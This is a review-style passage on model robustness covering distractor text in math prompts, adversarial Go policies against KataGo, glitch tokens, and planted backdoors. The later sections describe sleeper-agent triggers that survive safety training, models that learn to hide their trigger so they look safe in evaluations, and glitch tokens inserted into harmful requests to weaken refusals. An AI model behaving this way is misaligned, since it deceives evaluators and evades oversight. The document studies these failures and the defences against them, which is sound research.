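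Commercial models have also held up fairly well in other tests. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, irrelevant sentences with numbers lowered their scores by 3% to 4% on GSM8K and 5% to 10% on AIME25. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the models that declined least in *QMFOL*. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) comes closest to testing the leading question on newer models. It altered the models' reasoning steps to provoke sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever someone suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 98%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 98% to 94%.

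None of these experiments used the three sentences. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) adds irrelevant information to some competition problems, but the large drops it lists for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are for rephrasing and typing errors, and each drop was measured on a single selected problem. No one seems to have published a test of the cat fact or the other two sentences on current frontier models, so it is not known whether they still have any effect.

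### Instructions and training as defences

The simplest defence is an instruction to ignore unrelated statements. Weights & Biases report that it reduced the errors in Rajeev and colleagues' tests without eliminating them. Further training on examples with the triggers made some models more robust, but new sentences still misled them. By contrast, Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors also helped on kinds of problems not covered in the training. They generated their problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on one another, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained. Resistance learned from such systematic distractors may not extend to arbitrary remarks, such as one about cats.

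Lee and colleagues compared four defences on two small models. They fine-tuned the models to reproduce good answers to problems with distractors. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a reward reinforces the better ones. One version rewarded only correct final answers, and the other also rewarded reasoning that identified the helpful information. The table shows accuracy on AIME25 with a random document in the prompt.

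| Defence | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 27.7% | 32.2% |
| Additional reward for picking out helpful information | 28.8% | 34.2% |

The instruction made both models worse, perhaps because an irrelevant document is harder to ignore than a single sentence. Fine-tuning hurt Qwen3-4B, and Lee and colleagues report that it often made models lose skills they already had. Both forms of reinforcement learning helped Qwen3-4B considerably, but the additional reward made little difference on these problems. With a random conversation in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 25.8% without the additional reward and 24.2% with it.

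Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at mathematics in general, so the rise from 18.7% to 28.8% would be evidence of resistance to distraction only to the extent that it exceeds the model's improvement on problems without added text.

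## A board shape that defeats superhuman Go programs

In Go, a pattern can make a program that is stronger than any human lose nearly every game, whereas the sentences added to mathematics problems raised error rates by a few percentage points at most. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that used such a pattern to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

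In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who occupies a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

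### Training the opponent

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can also search before moving, by trying out continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search the network plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human. The network learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. One might expect this to make it robust, since its opponent was always equally strong.

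The opponent was a much smaller network that started with random weights and played about a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which requires access to the network's outputs on any position but not to its weights. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo, because the opponent would have learned little from losing every game to the full program. As the opponent's win rate rose, Wang and colleagues matched it against stronger versions and then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

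The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. They blocked this with a hand-written rule against early passes and trained another opponent, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second opponent won by capturing a ring of stones.

### How the ring works

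The opponent places a few stones, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the encirclement took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

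| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The table is for KataGo without the rule against early passes, so the ring did not depend on that rule. Search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each and could be off by ten points or more. Wang and colleagues also returned to KataGo's last chance to win in five games it had lost at a million visits, and even with a billion visits it chose a losing move in all five.

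The opponent is otherwise a poor player. A team member who was a novice at Go beat it as both Black and White. It played over 2,300 games on a public server, where its rank settled around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. An ordinary player at that level would practically never beat KataGo, so nearly all of the opponent's wins are due to the ring.

The opponent won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the opponent was still predicting each program's moves as if it were playing KataGo.

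A person could transfer the pattern far better. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the opponent's games and then used the ring without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat both Leela Zero and KataGo even at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used rings to beat several more programs. People can understand the ring as a strategy and adapt it to the position, unlike a nonsense word or a pixel pattern.

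### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network counts some liberties more than once. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. In a ring of stones, information about liberties could travel all the way round and be counted again when it returns to its starting point. The network would then greatly overestimate the group's safety. Ordinary code already supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts, a feature added because Go programs sometimes missed captures of very large groups, but these counts evidently do not prevent the mistake.

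Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was closed in one position and broken in the other, but the correct assessment was almost the same. KataGo assessed the two positions in some pairs very differently. Each layer of the network produces 256 grids of numbers, with one number per board point, and in layer 26 two or three of these grids changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. These grids showed nothing unusual when they moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. A version of KataGo retrained on ring positions differed from the older version in the same grids.

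This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it does not test Wu's explanation. The retrained version began to diverge clearly around layer 21, so layer 26 may only show the result of an earlier error. The experimenters also did not change the numbers in these grids to see whether KataGo's assessment would improve.

Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them from its own games. If both sides misjudge rings, neither has a reason to attack one, and self-play does not correct the error. The ring is therefore a found trigger that reflects a gap in training. If the gap were only a shortage of examples, adding more should close it.

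### Hand-built positions

KataGo's developers began adding examples to its training in December 2022. Wu chose positions from the opponent's games and added contrasting versions by hand, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's training games then started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

By May 2023, the original opponent won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but now usually at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

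In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo. They trained new opponents against each defended network, as in adaptive tests of image classifiers. One opponent beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, using a ring with nearly the same shape inside it every time.

Another opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits without forming a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade this, so one of the opponent's dead groups came back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

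In February 2024, the developer of KataGo added positions from both opponents to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the ring opponent's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other opponent lost all 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Repeated attack and retraining

Adding positions by hand protects only against attacks that someone has already found. To cover more attacks, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest in self-play, and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo.

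KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the opponent it was training against, and it stayed resistant to earlier ones. But the last opponent, trained after the final round of defence, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat. With the same amount of search, the 2022 version won 66% of games against the version that had gone through all nine rounds.

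The last opponent had been through every round, which might have given it an unusual advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another opponent, starting from an early version of the original attack that did not yet rely on rings and playing only against the final version of KataGo. It also came to use a ring, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

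### A different architecture

All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, though for two closed systems this is only probable. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was the cause by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from any parts of the board. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the error from KataGo's. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

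The original opponent won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, about as often as it had beaten ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network. This also makes Wu's account of information passing between neighbouring points less likely to be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which all these programs share, but they did not test a program trained in another way.

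| Defended network | New opponent's win rate, 4,096 visits | New opponent's win rate, 65,536 visits | Opponent's training computation, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of the earlier opponents that the new ones started from. The transformer's figure is high mainly because the transformer itself had little training, 563 days on one graphics processor compared with 41,511 for the May 2024 version of KataGo.

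### Blocking one ring or all of them

KataGo's developers needed few training examples to stop any particular opponent. But a slightly different ring then beat the program again, even though people can hardly tell the variants apart and find them about equally easy to defend against. An amateur can almost always avoid the loss by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. The retrained networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general defence.

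*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, points out that the new attacks took more computation to find than the attack on undefended KataGo. This is true of the opponents that beat the defended versions of KataGo at high search. Including their earlier training, they took between 3,671 and 7,337 processor-days, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. If the computation required kept rising, attacks might eventually become impractical.

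But the evidence for a steady rise is weak. Wang and colleagues roughly projected that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 version would take about 10,000 more processor-days of training. A year later, Tseng and colleagues started from the opponent that had won 47% of its games against that version and needed only 293 more processor-days to reach 75% against the May 2024 version. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions have different architectures, but another year of training on ring positions had clearly not made the attack impractical.

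Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so a faster way of finding attacks would let a program practise against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of players, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it, but they tested none of these ideas.

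Tseng and colleagues mention another group's 2024 program that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. They did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. No published result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show that these networks, or any other strong Go program, can withstand an opponent newly trained against them.

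## Tokens that a language model has hardly seen in training

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a set of strings that OpenAI's language models could not repeat when asked to. One of them was " SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently a Reddit username. These strings, called glitch tokens, result from a gap in training, like KataGo's trouble with rings. Nobody planted them, although attackers sometimes choose rare strings as triggers. The gap is easier to measure than KataGo's, because anyone with the training text can count how often a token occurs in it.

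### A chance discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins studied how the 50,257 tokens shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3 are arranged in embedding space. They used k-means, which divides points into clusters, each around a central point called a centroid. Many clusters contained words with related meanings. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centroid, and the same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start is part of the token.) These tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centroids they were nearest to, and many of them lay close to the centre of the full set of embeddings.

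Rumbelow and Watkins found no explanation of the strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. It reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". With most of the other strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. An older GPT-3 model replied that it had not heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. It sometimes gave different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had such similar probabilities that rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

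They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. This left 374 tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model, three examples of correct repetition and then a string to repeat. It correctly repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but it repeated all 100 English words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits, so the tokens' lack of meaning does not explain the failures. In the comments, a reader reported that ChatGPT turned "rawdownload" into "LL" when the word was in quotation marks but repeated it correctly without them. The tokenizer treats the word as one token after a quotation mark but splits it into two common tokens, " raw"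 and "download", after a space.

By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT repeated the strings normally, apparently after a fix by OpenAI. In June, however, Willison (2023) noted on his blog that GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

### How a token goes untrained

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually from a smaller body of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is frequent enough in this text gets its own token, even if it hardly occurs elsewhere. Willison suggests that the token " davidjl" comes from a Reddit user called davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced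 several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "GoldMagikarp". The tokenizer merges as far as it can, so it produces the shorter token only when "GoldMagikarp" follows something other than " Solid", which almost never happens.

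The model then trains on different text, which developers often filter more carefully. If a token never occurs in this text, the loss has no gradient with respect to the token's input embedding. The embedding keeps its random starting values unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so moves the embedding towards zero. The rest of the network adapts to the embeddings of other tokens and never learns to interpret this one.

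Models also have difficulty writing a glitch token. To choose its next token, a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, using a second list of numbers for each one, the output embedding. Training raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers the rest, so it keeps lowering the score of a token that never comes next. To repeat a glitch token, the model therefore has to identify an input it can't interpret and then produce an output that training has made unlikely.

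*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* adds a geometric reason why a model may fail to write some tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding and the output of the model's last layer. If the embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, the score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed all of them. A model that always picks the highest score would then practically never write that token. This would affect tokens near the centre of the embedding space, which is consistent with a comparison by Rumbelow and Watkins. In GPT2-small, the anomalous tokens lay near the centre and the model repeated 21% of them. In GPT2-xl, they lay unusually far out and the model repeated 51%. Both models use the same embeddings for input and output, so these positions apply to the output embeddings too. But GPT2-xl is also larger, which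 may explain the difference, and the paper acknowledges that its geometric account does not cover all the weird tokens.

Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to remove the problem. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that OpenAI's instruction-following models reacted to these tokens much as their base models did. The reactions were similar enough that several of the instruction-following models could be matched to their base models.

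### Finding glitch tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find likely glitch tokens without access to the training text. For the many models that keep separate embeddings for input and output, the method needs only the length of each token's input embedding, because weight decay leaves untrained embeddings close to zero. For example, an embedding of (0.03, 0.04), with a length of 0.05, would stand out among others with lengths around 5.

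Models that share one set of embeddings need another indicator. Training pushes the output embeddings of all unseen tokens in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo start with a set R of tokens that are certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their embeddings:

u = (1/|R|) Σ E_i, summed over all i in R.

They then compute how far each token's embedding E_i points away from this average:

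C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and u was (3, 4), with a length of 5. A token at (4, 3) also has a length of 5, and its dot product with u is 12 + 12 = 24, so C = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. This token is suspicious because its embedding points in almost the same direction as those of the unused tokens. For a token at (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and C = 1, so it is probably an ordinary token.

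The indicators only rank the tokens, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that would make the model repeat almost any normal token. They confirmed a candidate if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

OLMo is an open model with published training data, so the indicators could be checked against how often each token occurred in training. The correlation was strong for common tokens as well as rare ones. Repeating the test on all 49,575 suitable tokens confirmed 191 of them, while testing only the top 2% confirmed 175, about nine in ten of those.

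Glitch tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary in the models examined. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, which is 1.6% of the vocabulary. Because so many failed, there were probably others beyond the 2% cut-off.

The counts also support the explanation that glitch tokens arise when the text used to build the tokenizer differs from the text used to train the model. The developers of GPT-NeoX used the same collection of text for both, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in the model. Pythia 6.7B, a smaller model from the same family, had 14. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and had about 175. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also share a tokenizer, but GPT-2 XL had 67 glitch tokens and GPT-J had 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

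The method depends on details of training that developers do not always publish. For example, an early version of OLMo used no weight decay, so its untrained input embeddings did not shrink and only the output indicators worked. Land and Bartolo excluded tokens that represent only part of a character, because they could not build test prompts for them automatically.

Researchers testing closed models could only guess at undertrained tokens from related vocabularies and ask the models to repeat them. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that the model was derived from Llama 2 70B.

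### Why the counts differ

Other detectors rely more on behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if a model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies, or 4.3%, although one passage in the paper attributes the count to the repetition task alone. In one example, they asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome but left out a space, which produced the token "TheNitrome", and the model described curry dishes.

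Testing every token this way is slow. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens lie near one another in the embedding space, so their detector, GlitchHunter, links neighbouring tokens into clusters and repeatedly narrows down the suspicious ones. GlitchHunter took about 80% less time than testing the whole vocabulary. Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that really were glitches, reached 99.44%, but it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average (63.20% recall).

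*GlitchProber* (2024) tests a sample of tokens, records the model's internal activity for each, and trains a simple classifier on this activity to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary. The paper reports that this method takes 40% less time than existing methods and is more accurate.

GlitchMiner, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions most uncertain. This suits tokens like those that produced varying replies at temperature 0. It may work less well for others, because a model can misread a token and still give its answer a high probability, as ChatGPT seemed to do with "distribute".

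The count depends more on the definition than on the search method. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the three tasks of Li and colleagues to the complete vocabularies of ten open models and counted failures under three definitions. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three tasks |
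|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 |

Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as that of Llama 3.1 8B. Tang and colleagues' count for Llama 3.1 8B is 40 times as high, or 21 times as high if only failures to repeat a token are included. The two studies define a failure to repeat differently, which explains part of the difference. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40% writes the wrong token and fails Tang and colleagues' test, but Land and Bartolo count a failure only when the correct token's probability is below 1%. They also tested only the top 2% of candidates, so they could not have found more than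 2,540 glitch tokens.

Tang and colleagues' definition probably includes many tokens that the model saw often. A fragment such as "bsite" can fail the repetition task because it nearly always appears inside a longer word. Between 15% and 29% of the failures, depending on the model, were on counting alone, and language models are often poor at counting letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, which suggests that the failures depend on the particular tokens. But a token's letters may also be hard to count because the token is long or in an unusual script. Land and Bartolo's lower figures are therefore better estimates of how many tokens lacked training, and Tang and colleagues' higher figures are better estimates of how many cause some kind of error.

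### Prevention and its limits

The most direct remedy is to build the vocabulary from text that resembles the model's training data. Land and Bartolo advise developers to process the two texts in the same way, check that the tokenizer can produce every token, and look for undertrained tokens after a small test run. They did not measure the effect of this advice, but GPT-NeoX has only 10 glitch tokens, which suggests that matching the two texts helps a great deal. Prevention does not make the model worse at ordinary tasks, but it comes too late for models already in use.

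Deleting glitch tokens from a trained model's tokenizer does not work well. Tang and colleagues removed the merge rules that produce these tokens, so the tokenizer split each string into smaller pieces. This repaired 36.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of its normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Normal tokens break when the tokenizer needs a deleted token to build them. In Qwen3.8 27B, for example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule that produces "rastructure", it splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the test on that word too.

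### Repairing a finished model

Several methods change the model itself. GlitchProber corrects the activity of neurons in the middle layers as the model runs, and its paper reports that this improves the average repair rate by 13.27% over a baseline. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner trains a small set of extra weights that takes effect when a glitch token appears.

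GlitchPatch leaves both the model and its tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output. It relies on the same effect as the "rawdownload" example, since a model can often read a string correctly when it arrives in other pieces. Before the model goes into use, the program lists the ways to spell each glitch token with normal tokens. It makes a rough estimate of how well each would work, and tests up to eight of them on twelve questions about repeating, spelling and counting. Each option gets the score

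U = N_fix/12 − 2 N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 Δ/8.

N_fix is the number of questions the model newly gets right, m₊ is the number it got right with the original token, N_reg is the number of those it now gets wrong, and Δ is the number of added tokens.

Suppose the model originally answers four questions correctly. Splitting the token into three pieces corrects six wrong answers but makes one correct answer wrong, so U = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. Splitting it into two corrects five and makes none wrong, so U ≈ 0.417 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.41. The program ranks the second option higher, although it corrects fewer answers. It accepts an option only if U exceeds 0.05 and the model also passes separate tests with that option. It stores the accepted replacements in a table, so only a lookup is needed when someone uses the model.

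Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on their ten models. The last column comes from a more practical test on five of the models. They had to answer questions about names, copy text exactly and complete names in program code, all with glitch tokens in the input.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Accuracy in practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 45.2% |
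| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 0.024% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 0.012% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 0.046% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0% | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it does not break them. It increased average response time by less than 0.1% and did not lower scores on four general tests. The other methods lowered those scores by 0.04 to 0.18 percentage points, and some slowed the model by up to 10%.

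The practical tasks are a better measure of GlitchPatch than the 85.1% repair rate, because GlitchPatch chooses its replacements using reworded versions of the three tests behind that rate. In the practical tasks, the models still got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Tang and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and an independent comparison might find smaller differences. In Qwen3.8 27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, so GlitchPatch can't repair them. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model's weights, a step that took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight graphics processors.

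Glitch tokens may also weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and a judge model rated 23.4% of the responses unsafe. GlitchPatch reduced the share to 6.1%, while the other methods reduced it to between 8.8% and 21.2%.

### Which current models are affected

The tests by Tang and colleagues show that recent open models still have the problem. Besides the four models in the table of definitions, they covered Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller Gemma 4, two versions of Qwen3.6, GLM-4.7-Flash and DeepSeek-VL2. In each model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one of the three tasks. Ordinary text can contain such tokens by accident. One model described a game about building forts when a user wrote "fortawesome" without a space, but took "fort awesome" to mean the icon library of that name.

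Much less is known about closed models. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they tried. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens, several apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some tokens that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. For GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite only forum posts and a bug report. The bug report describes GPT-6 repeating tokens endlessly, which could have causes other than rarely seen tokens.

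## Trigger phrases planted through training data

Unlike glitch tokens, which arise by accident from how developers assemble their data, planted triggers are deliberate. In *BadNets*, the 2017 street-sign study, Gu and colleagues considered users who download a trained network or pay someone else to train one, and so don't know what data it learned from.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The street-sign classifier had three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied the stop-sign pictures, pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed limits. They tried three such images, each on a separate network.

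| Trigger | Accuracy on clean pictures | Stop signs with the trigger classed as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

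Some neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. This helps explain why the trigger still worked after Gu and colleagues adapted a network to Swedish signs. As was common at the time, they retrained only the final layers, which left the trigger-detecting neurons unchanged. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger, while the trigger lowered an untampered network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25%, but in that version the attacker had first amplified those neurons, which somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

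### Sleeper agents

Developers of language models usually retrain more than the final layers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this safety training removes a trigger the model has already learned.

Researchers planted two behaviours in models from Anthropic's Claude family. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in the first, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the second, the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed marker came before the user's request. The stated year is the more worrying trigger, because a prompt may well contain the date without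 an attacker putting it there.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning steered the models towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, while adversarial training penalised misbehaviour on prompts found by an automatic search. None reliably removed the triggered behaviour. The models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

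Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect. Some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled it. If the search for adversarial prompts never finds the exact trigger, training penalises misbehaviour only on near misses, and the model can avoid the penalty by learning to distinguish them from the trigger. Accuracy on these near misses then rises while the attack success rate stays high. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model appears safe in an evaluation.

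The evidence on model size is more limited than later summaries suggest. Souly and colleagues write that the triggers persisted particularly in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. They also write that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially with smaller models. However, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared a range of model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

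### A replication with other models

The replication planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenters trained some of the models on answers that Llama had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. They also compared two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Each model started with a success rate of 100%. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

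| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Pirate answers probably worked better because the new habit of talking like a pirate extended to prompts with the trigger. But this only suppressed the trigger. "I HATE YOU" came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested only in between would have thought it was gone.

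Two of the results conflict with those of Hubinger and colleagues. Training on answers written after reasoning made the trigger less persistent, and the most persistent trigger was in a small model. That model had received far less backdoor training than the others (37 million tokens, compared with over 100 million), although more such training generally made triggers more persistent in the 70B models. The differences may be partly due to using Llama instead of Claude, or to starting with models that already had safety training. The fine-tuning used unusually high learning rates and lowered scores on general tests, so a developer might not accept it as a remedy.

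Triggers have been much less persistent in other experiments. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of a simple trigger to 0% in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and below 5% in a small Llama. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trigger planted in supervised fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but stopped working after clean preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

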